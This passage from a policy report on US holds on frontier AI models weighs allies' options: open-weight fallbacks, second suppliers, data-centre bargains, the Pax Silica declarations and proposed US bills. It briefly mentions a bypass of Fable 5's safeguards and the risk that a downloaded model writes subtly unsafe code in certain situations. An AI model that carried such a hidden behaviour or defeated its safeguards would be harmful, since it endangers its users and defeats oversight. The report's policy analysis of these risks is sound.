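For an organisation that only needs to keep working if it loses access to American models, downloading a model is cheaper than building one. The main expense is running it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip holds 141. A bank therefore needs at least eight of these chips, in a server worth several hundred thousand dollars, to serve even a handful of staff. It can rent the server instead, but American companies hold most of the European cloud market, and the European Commission puts European providers' share at 15 per cent.

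In late 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. METR estimates that the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles about every 110 days. At that rate, when the best public model can handle tasks of 27 hours, a model four months behind can handle tasks of roughly 13 hours, and one six months behind roughly 9. Either is enough for a great deal of office work and ordinary programming. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the most capable Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does, though it doubts that they will match Mythos 5 soon. Anthropic found in June that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the flaws in Amazon's report.

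Large European companies were already using Chinese models. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Siemens works with DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models, and Renault uses DeepSeek with models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

A downloaded model still leaves its user dependent on others. Dubach (2026) points out in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* that computing hardware, cloud services and updates would remain hard to replace in a cut-off. The hardware is mostly American in design and subject to American export controls. Updates depend on a Chinese company choosing to publish them and on Beijing allowing it. Alibaba already keeps some of its largest Qwen models closed. Neither Washington nor Beijing can take back a downloaded copy, but a company that keeps using the same copy falls further behind with each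 release. A downloaded model is also a security risk, because nobody can yet inspect its trillion parameters and rule out that it writes subtly unsafe code in certain situations. Hosted models carry the same risk, but most European ministries would rather take it with an American supplier.

The supply of new open models was uncertain on the American side too. On 24 July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter organised by Microsoft in favour of open weights. OpenAI signed later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent US government limits on open models, and considers the worry about such limits reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, another researcher in the Science Media Center's collection, warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing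 weights, and said Europe therefore needs several providers of its own.

American holds may also make open models a worse substitute for American ones. Developers can use distillation to keep up, but it requires access to a stronger model's answers. The French Council thought the June order was partly meant to stop Chinese laboratories from doing this. If it is right, open models will fall further behind the frontier as Washington restricts more models, just when allies have more use for a substitute.

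Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, suggested that allies could build an open model a few months behind the frontier and present it to Washington as a way to keep the world's best open model from being Chinese. Leicht doubted that this would please the Americans, because it would give trillion-dollar companies only about four months to sell each model before a free one undercut them, and would give terrorists every dangerous ability on the same schedule. He also questioned whether it would be cheap, since a project that did its own research would cost almost as much as a frontier laboratory, and one that relied on copying would need the frontier to remain open. His first objection applies less to allies than he suggests, because Chinese developers already publish models on roughly that schedule, but his objection about cost is harder to answer.

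### Second suppliers, fallback models and contracts

Most companies do not want to run any model themselves. Their usual precaution is to buy from several suppliers and write their software so that it can switch between them. A small layer of software sends each request to the first-choice model, and to another if the first does not respond. This layer is easy to write, but testing takes more work. Instructions tuned for one model often give worse results on another, so a company has to check its important tasks on both and repeat the check with each new version.

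A second American supplier would have been enough protection against the 12 June order, which covered only Anthropic's two newest models. Customers could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A second American supplier offers much less protection against the August review framework, which applies to developers in general.

Some companies also have less choice than they appear to. Many buy several models through one cloud company, so they can easily switch models but not cloud providers. Hale reported in November that most firms doubted they could leave their main provider quickly in an emergency (*Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly*, 2026).

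Contracts can add a legal promise to technical backups, and Microsoft's are the best-developed example. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would fight any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary. According to Lascano Tribin, in an article by staff at the public relations firm Edelman, Microsoft has since made this promise legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the Commission. In case it loses, it keeps backup copies of its code in Switzerland and has arranged for European partners to keep services going.

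This goes well beyond the verbal assurance that India reported, because the customer can enforce a contract and the partner has code it can run. A similar arrangement would be difficult for a frontier model. The equivalent of the code in Switzerland would be a copy of the model's weights, which developers guard more closely than anything else. The Commerce Department treated answering a foreigner's question as an export, so it would be unlikely to let developers send the whole model abroad. Going to court, as promised, is also slow. Commerce lifted the June controls before any judge had ruled on Legion LegalTech's lawsuit. An AI company could still usefully promise its foreign customers notice, refunds and continued access to an older model, as long as the government's order allowed it.

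American suppliers also sell products meant to calm these fears. Sacra lists Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, launched in January 2026, and Microsoft software that runs on government machines with no internet connection. A disconnected system is hard to switch off from outside, but its owner has to get each new model from the supplier.

Most European firms that commented publicly did not want to leave American services. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told Raconteur that they choose American companies for scale, performance, maturity and speed to market. SAP, Europe's largest software company, wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable", and Volvo and Stellantis had voiced similar concerns. One of Raconteur's interviewees feared that concerns about sovereignty would lead firms to put off using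 AI, which would harm them more than an occasional interruption.

That choice is defensible for a single company. If a model is unavailable for three weeks once every few years and a fallback can handle most tasks, the company can expect to lose much less from the interruption than from using a weaker model every day. The choice is less sensible for a whole economy, because the interruption would hit everyone at once and because European suppliers stay small as long as each customer reasons this way. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe summarised the "buy European" camp's reply as short-term pain for long-term gain, with guaranteed demand allowing local suppliers to grow until they can compete. Europe's record in cloud computing gives little support to either side. Its providers' market share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 without such a guarantee, and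 nobody knows whether one would have prevented the decline.

### Bargaining for access

Leicht preferred a different approach, in which allies make themselves so useful that the United States would lose a lot by cutting them off. In the simplest version, an ally trades computing power for access. American developers are short of chips and electricity to run their models, and many American towns object to new data centres. An ally could offer a site, a grid connection and quick permits, and let the developer or a cloud company pay for the building. In return, it could ask for a contract guaranteeing that every model on sale in the United States goes on sale in the host country at the same time.

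Leicht advised making these deals with companies, because agreements with the US government were fragile. His example was the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain. In December 2025, he said, American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI later backed away from its British data centre project. A company with billions invested abroad would have its own reasons to ask Washington for an exemption if a hold seemed likely.

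An ally has something to offer only if data centres can be built there quickly. A developer can get a large American data centre in 18 to 24 months, by Leicht's estimate, and will not wait four years for a European one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reached the same conclusion from a financial model of the industry, in which how soon a site gets power matters more than taxes or energy prices. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. The Commission's package could help by creating zones where developers get permits within 12 months. Blancato criticises those zones because American cloud companies would benefit most, but that benefit is an advantage for a government that wants something to trade for access.

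Reed objected that a developer is powerless once Washington has decided, as Anthropic had just discovered. Leicht replied that Fable 5 was a "red herring", because Americans had lost it too, so parity had held. Parity broke down on 26 June, when Commerce restored American institutions' access to Mythos 5 while foreign ones waited. Leicht had partly allowed for this. He thought data centres would secure equal access only to products on general sale, and that access to restricted models would also require allied firms to meet American standards on security and on ties to China. No country had yet signed a deal of the kind he described, so the mechanism was still untested.

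A tougher version would use allies' existing control over parts of the chip supply chain as leverage. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print circuits on the most advanced chips. South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment. ASML's monopoly is the most likely of these to give an ally power over Washington, if any of them does.

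In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China an older type of ASML machine. The Dutch appeared to do well. The United States imposed costly controls on its own equipment makers first, and ASML kept shipping to China for months after the two governments reached a deal. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

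But the two sides had agreed that timetable in advance, and the Dutch withdrew some of the export licences soon after the Americans noticed how many machines were leaving. Washington also had a stronger tool, the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The machines easily qualify because their light source comes from San Diego. The Biden administration held the rule back mainly because it valued its alliances. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation, and several said afterwards that they should have moved faster. This is discouraging for allies in 2026, because the Dutch were protected by one administration's attitude, which a later administration might not share.

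The author concludes that a country has real leverage only if it controls something its opponent cannot replace, would be hurt less than its opponent by cutting off supply, and can withstand retaliation in other areas. ASML meets the first condition and fails the other two. Casteels (2026) adds in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that less than 1 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe, so a Dutch embargo would mostly punish ASML. He also describes a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls or face the foreign direct product rule for any machine with even one American component. The Dutch sent a trade delegation to Washington to lobby against it.

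The case has limits as a guide to AI models. Washington wanted the Dutch to give up sales to China, which mattered a great deal to American strategy. Selling a model to a Dutch bank on the same day as to an American one would require little sacrifice from the United States, so a little leverage might be enough to secure it. Allies can also offer cooperation, not just withhold it. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must compensate allies for the uneven economic costs of its chip controls if it wants them to keep cooperating.

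In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj proposes that allies pool assets such as Dutch lithography, Korean memory and Japanese equipment, and negotiate for access as a group before anyone spends $500 billion on a joint model project. He admits that Washington could persuade members to leave one by one, but argues that this would also end a joint model project, and that a failed negotiation would cost much less. Leicht wrote that Britain, South Korea and Japan still thought they could do better alone, which is a reason to expect defections. Events mostly supported their view. Japan got Mythos Preview through its finance minister and Britain regained its early access through lobbying, and neither had to share what it obtained.

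The German Marshall Fund proposed a milder measure, a transatlantic working group on frontier AI where governments could settle disputes over export controls before they became crises. It would build on a commitment by Brussels and Washington to pursue an agreement recognising each other's cybersecurity certification. The Fund argues that no export control regime for frontier AI can work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The Dutch talks suggest, however, that Washington can get such participation by pressure. A working group would not have stopped Lutnick from sending the letter, but it would require very little and would address one problem from June, when the order reached allies without notice and they had no agreed place to object.

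### Whether trust fell in practice

European politicians sounded less trusting after June. Opinion surveys seem to show the same change, but most are poor evidence about the shutdown. Euronews' *Do EU citizens want the bloc to limit its reliance on foreign tech?* (2026) reported on a study that found Europeans wanted less dependence on foreign technology, but the article appeared on 24 June, too soon for the study to have measured much of the effect. TechSpot's *Many Europeans would avoid companies that rely on US tech firms* (2026) reported that four in five European consumers consider whether a company uses European technology. Proton, which sells European alternatives to American services, commissioned that survey. Edelman's 2026 Trust Barometer found that 63 per cent of Germans trusted companies headquartered in Germany and 34 per cent trusted foreign ones. Those foreign companies were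 not only American ones, and people in every country Edelman compared preferred their own country's companies.

Figures on companies are mixed. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, cites research by CUDO Compute, which sells cloud services, in which 46 per cent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market. However, 43 per cent said cost and performance still outweighed sovereignty. The evidence does not include a survey that asked the same kinds of firm the same questions before and after 12 June.

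Some government buyers moved away from American suppliers. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, for large-scale data analysis, and its German counterpart also changed supplier, according to the German Marshall Fund. Agencies plan such changes over many months, so the shutdown is unlikely to have caused them. The French change also doesn't remove American technology altogether, since Raconteur lists ChapsVision among the companies that use American AI models as well as European and Chinese ones.

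Other purchases came before the shutdown. In April, the Commission awarded four contracts for sovereign cloud services, worth up to €180 million in total. One went to a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, and its service runs partly on Google's technology. The other three services use European technology and got a higher sovereignty rating. The Dutch government had also blocked an American bid for Solvinity, the company that operates the country's digital identity system, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty push balancing autonomy with openness*. But in May, Thales and Telefónica each signed with Google to offer sovereign cloud services in Germany and Spain.

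The clearest sign of a change after June is in cybersecurity. In November, *European firms are ditching US cybersecurity firms* (Hale, 2026) relayed a report that digital sovereignty was "becoming a buying decision" in that market. The shutdown could explain such a shift, because security teams were the customers who most wanted Mythos, but so could several other causes, including tariffs and older worries about American access to European data. A Microsoft outage that month also revived the argument about European alternatives, though no US government action was involved. Euronews found that those alternatives were growing but remained a fraction of the size of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

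Sales of American models had been rising fast. Birchall reports that Anthropic's revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in the year to June. That figure shows how dependent customers had become by the time of the shutdown, but it does not cover what they did next. Regional sales for the second half of the year would be a better test, although even strong growth would not prove that trust had survived, because a company can expect another cut-off and still buy the best model available. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously until that weekend, and that there was no ready alternative to switch to.

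Governments did much the same. The EU joined Pax Silica within two weeks of the shutdown, as its ambassadors had decided earlier, and no member state is known to have tried to reverse the decision. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to the German Marshall Fund, the plan aims to strengthen Europe's own ability to evaluate advanced models and to set up secure ways to access them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had Mythos 5 by September. India kept asking for Anthropic's models while looking for ways to depend on them less.

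## The San Francisco Declaration and proposed rules for future holds, November and December 2026

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It describes what members should protect in much more detail than the declaration of December 2025, but no reported provision gives them a stronger claim to American models. That autumn, Americans were debating when their government should be able to stop a model, and their decision could affect foreign users more than the declaration.

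### What the ten governments agreed to protect

The United States signed the declaration with Britain, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg had invited the other countries to what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the department's press release, the signatories agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and that they would work together to protect two kinds of asset.

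The first is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials and knowledge, along with the parts and factories needed to produce them. A technology is sensitive if a hostile actor could gain a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, by stealing or acquiring it. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

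A frontier model easily fits the first definition. It is software, and the Commerce Department based its June order on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain one. An American official defending a similar order could now point out that nine partners had agreed to treat the protection of such technology as "a shared endeavour". The declaration also calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules against "undue access, influence or control", whereas the original text only acknowledged the importance of cooperating on this.

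An ally could try to use the second definition in reply. The declaration counts disruption of digital systems as a serious harm, and a hospital in Seoul that relied on a hosted model would suffer one if Washington withdrew it. But South Korea would have to argue that the model was critical infrastructure and that the signatories meant disruption to include an American security measure. The declaration's language on economic coercion would help even less, since Washington is not known to have demanded anything in exchange for the models it withheld in June.

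The declaration also lets each government decide what counts as sensitive. It does not create a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of joint export restrictions, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 that relays reports by the Financial Times and Euronews. Japan therefore doesn't have to copy American controls, but it has no say in what the United States adds to its own list.

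### Access and the five working groups

According to the press release's paraphrase, the declaration's signatories stressed the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This is weaker than the original declaration, in which they said they would "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", because it recognises the importance of access without saying they will try to provide it. The older clause still stands for those who signed it, but a partner hoping that the experience of June would lead to a firmer promise did not get one.

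The San Francisco Declaration also says that diversified, trusted supply chains reduce excessive dependence and help countries keep their access to critical technologies. The signatories were mainly thinking of minerals and components, many of which come from China. But the reasoning applies just as well to a Korean bank that relies on one American model, and would lead the bank to find a second supplier outside the United States.

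The governments proposed five working groups to turn these principles into joint work:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors of the economy
- supply chain cooperation across the whole technology stack
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

Two of these groups could take up access to models. The original declaration included frontier models in the technology stack, so a signatory could raise the subject in the third group. The fifth group could agree on how the US government should warn its partners of a hold. Neither group is known to have such a task, and their members would probably be diplomats from foreign and economic ministries. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department issued the June order and the White House made the later requests. If neither Commerce nor the White House takes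 part, a working group could agree on a procedure that does not bind the officials who impose the next hold.

The money announced for Pax Silica is also meant for other purposes. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a planned $250 million fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, and a proposed cargo verification system, starting in Panama and costing up to $50 million. The article found no record of how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also raises the question of how companies excluded from "trusted-shipper" status could have errors corrected. Companies left off the list of trusted partners for AI models had been asking the same question since June.

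The Senate Appropriations Committee has called for a State Department strategy on Pax Silica. The call appears only in committee papers so far, but it gives allies and their supporters in Congress an opening to ask what the partnership offers on AI models.

### The members that did not sign

All ten signatories had joined Pax Silica by the end of February 2026, but later members had made them a minority by November. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories of the original Pax Silica declaration by August, so at least fifteen did not sign in San Francisco. The non-signers include Sweden, Finland, Norway, Greece, Germany, the Netherlands, the EU itself, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama.

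The EU's reasons for not signing are the best documented. Member states did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and they had not finished coordinating their positions in time for it to sign four days later. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that they objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. Some wanted objective criteria for what counts as sensitive technology or critical infrastructure, because they worried that Washington would use loose terms to press them into new restrictions. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that French critics had called Pax Silica itself an attempt to "colonize Europe".

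Trump administration officials also wanted the declaration to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as President Trump had ordered federal agencies to do in September. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood the new term to mean AI, since European law already defines "artificial intelligence" and a different term could cause legal confusion. The final text has a footnote to that effect for some participants.

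The working group on innovation policy could cause more trouble. Washington dislikes the EU's AI Act and, as 观察者网 reports, wants to use Pax Silica to promote lighter regulation. But the Act also lets the Commission demand access to models for inspection. If the EU weakened the Act to please the working group, it would give up one of the few legal powers over American developers that do not depend on Washington's goodwill.

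These disputes were about European independence and do not seem to have involved access to models. Even in June, the Commission was seeking access to hardware. According to Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*, it planned to seek confirmation that the United States would guarantee the EU advanced semiconductors without export restrictions. That guarantee would help Europeans run their own models, but it would not stop Washington from switching off a hosted one.

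American officials expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission to sign within days of the ceremony. No comparable explanation has emerged for the absent members outside Europe. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in the Philippines, more than 70 organisations have formed a network against a huge Pax Silica industrial hub, and tens of thousands of people have protested. But the Philippine government has agreed to the hub, and nothing links the protests to its absence from San Francisco.

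Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* reports that China's foreign ministry objected, saying that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs around it.

### Amodei's plan to slow development

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline of legislation for the leading American developers. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

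These measures govern what laboratories may build and how quickly. A blocked training run produces no model for anyone, so a bank in Toronto and one in New York would be equally affected, and neither would lose a tool it was already using. Allies would be in a far better position than they were after 26 June, when only American institutions had Mythos 5.

The waiting period need not delay sales either, because it restricts the developer's own use of its model. It could also ease the dispute over British testing. In September the White House wanted American agencies to finish testing new models before Britain's AI Security Institute started. If American agencies took the full 30 days that the June order allows, a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave British testers one or two months to examine a model before it began helping to build its successor, although they would still need access to it.

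Slower development at the frontier would also reduce the disadvantage of being behind. At METR's estimated rate, when the frontier model is good for 27-hour tasks, a user six months behind has a model good for tasks of about 9 hours. If the waiting periods stretched the doubling time from 110 days to 150, the same user would have a model good for tasks of nearly 12 hours. This assumes the user stays six months behind, but an open-weight developer outside the American rules might well catch up.

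An ally would have more reason to worry about who decides, because the US government would have the power to block training. A British or Japanese minister who thought a model was too dangerous, or badly needed, would have no vote. David Sacks, the president's adviser, attacked the plan for a different reason, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Rules that only the largest American companies could afford to follow would also leave foreign customers with fewer alternative suppliers.

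### The bills in Congress

Anthropic had already been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The Commerce Department would have struggled to meet that standard in June because, by Anthropic's account, the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards unlocked only what weaker models already on sale could do. Officials may have had secret evidence of something worse, but they would have had to show it to a judge. Foreign customers would have benefited from that hearing without taking part, because Anthropic would have been defending their access along with its own sales.

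How much the bill would protect allies depends on how it would change the government's other powers. If it left export controls as they are, the commerce secretary could avoid the court by sending another letter that applied only to foreigners. The strict test would then protect Americans but not allies. The most important clause for allies would therefore be one that makes the court procedure the only way to stop a model.

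Such a law would also not have covered most holds in 2026. The White House used no known legal power when it objected over Mythos Preview in April, or when it later made requests about GPT-5.6 and the British institute. Of the holds that delayed allies' access, only the one of 12 June began with an order. Making orders harder to obtain could lead officials to rely more on requests, which leave a foreign government with no document to challenge.

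Safety advocates disliked the bill for the opposite reason, and considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A lower threshold for blocking models would probably mean more interruptions for foreign customers, but it would also let the government act sooner against a model that hackers could use to attack them. A bank in Frankfurt needs both uninterrupted access and safety, so a stricter American law is not necessarily bad for it. The bank's main concerns are whether a block also applies to Americans and whether the German government can find out the reason for it.

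### The White House accord

The White House took a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and guards against cyber, biological and chemical risks.
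2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for parts of the accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

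None of the four layers deals with who may use a model, so the accord gives foreign customers no right to use one. The audits could still help allies indirectly. In June, allied governments had to rely on American officials and Anthropic to tell them how dangerous Fable 5 was. An auditor's report on the model's safeguards, if allies could see it, would give them a third opinion. Under the accord, those reports go to the company's board. A developer could offer to share a version with its foreign customers' governments to reassure those customers, though the White House might ask it not to.

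The January standards might also make holds rarer. If companies and officials agree in advance on which controls are adequate, they have less to argue about when someone finds a flaw. But a company that met every standard could still receive an export control letter, since the accord does not limit what the Commerce Department may do.

### What a dependable assurance would contain

The holds of 2026 suggest five things an ally would need before it could rely on an American promise of access:

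- **A published standard.** Customers should be able to read what makes a model too dangerous to sell and what would bring it back.
- **Notice.** Washington should tell partner governments before a hold begins, or at the latest when it begins.
- **Reasons.** Partner governments should learn what the danger is, in confidence if necessary.
- **Equal treatment of named partners.** Customers in listed countries should lose and regain a model when comparable American customers do.
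- **A route of appeal.** Someone other than the official who imposed the hold should be able to lift it.

Neither the San Francisco Declaration, as reported, nor the original Pax Silica text contains any of the five elements. The accord doesn't either, apart from the coming standards for companies' own controls. India said it was assured in June that access would last, but the assurance included no procedure to follow if access stopped. Parts of the five elements exist elsewhere.

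| Element | Closest American text | What an ally would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Anthropic's draft bill, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk | A law, since the bill is a proposal and the August review framework is secret |
| Notice | None for holds on hosted models | Any warning at all |
| Reasons | Anthropic's draft bill, which would make the government justify a block in court | A right to see the evidence |
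| Equal treatment of named partners | The diffusion rule of January 2025, which listed 18 partners | Coverage of hosted models, and a government willing to enforce the rule |
| Route of appeal | Anthropic's draft bill, and existing export regulations | An independent judge whom a foreign customer could approach |

Surprisingly, the fourth element appears in the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration rejected for offending allies. The rule did offend allies in the second tier, but it gave Japan and Britain a listed status they could cite, which Pax Silica has never done.

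Ordinary export control also gives applicants more protection than Anthropic's customers had in June. When BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, intends to refuse a licence, its regulations require it to tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a reply. They also let people directly harmed by most BIS decisions appeal to the under secretary who runs the agency. In June that was Jeffrey Kessler, who later defended the order before Congress, so he would not have been an independent judge of an appeal.

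Equal treatment would probably benefit allies the most relative to the burden on the United States. It would have put foreign Glasswing partners that met Anthropic's security requirements on the 26 June list alongside American ones, although it would not have kept Fable 5 online on 12 June. It also does not depend on foreign ministries complaining, because American companies that lose a model will press for its return, and allies would get it back at the same time.

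In exchange, Washington could reasonably ask named partners to screen who uses the models, report misuse and stop customers from reselling access. Officials suspected a Korean company in the Mythos programme of ties to China, and they would not want to guarantee access to every firm in a listed country. The San Francisco signatories have already accepted a general duty to protect sensitive technology, which covers much of what Washington would want from such a bargain.

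### Whether an urgent danger rules out notice

A government facing an urgent danger cannot promise to give notice. If a model can break into power stations and someone has just defeated its safeguards, a public warning that it will go offline tomorrow gives attackers a reason to act before then. Telling twenty governments in confidence increases the chance of a leak. American officials stress practical dangers of this kind. At the June summit Helberg said that they viewed danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", as quoted in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

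The objection is sound for a withdrawal, but it mostly concerns advance notice to the public. Treasury Secretary Bessent heard about Amazon's discovery on Thursday 11 June, and Anthropic received the letter late on Friday afternoon. US officials could have telephoned London and Tokyo on Friday, even if only minutes before sending the letter. British officials would then have known what was happening when their hospitals and companies began asking.

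Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can authorise wiretapping in an emergency but must apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for AI models would have let Commerce take Fable 5 offline on 12 June but required it to explain the danger to a judge by 19 June. The hold would then have ended unless the judge approved it. Instead, it lasted until the end of the month without any court ruling on it. The rule would be a modest safeguard, since judges tend to defer to the government on national security and the surveillance court has approved most applications. But officials would have to write down their reasons, and every hold would end on a set date unless someone renewed it.

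Urgency is a much weaker argument against giving notice of a pre-release hold. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the public did not yet have the model, so no attacker could have rushed to use it before a deadline. Officials had been looking at it for about a month and could have told allied governments that a review was under way, how long it might last and whether any of their institutions could apply for early access. The same is true of every model that goes through the August framework. Pre-release holds have become the usual kind, so emergencies that make notice impossible account for a shrinking share of the cases where allies would want it.
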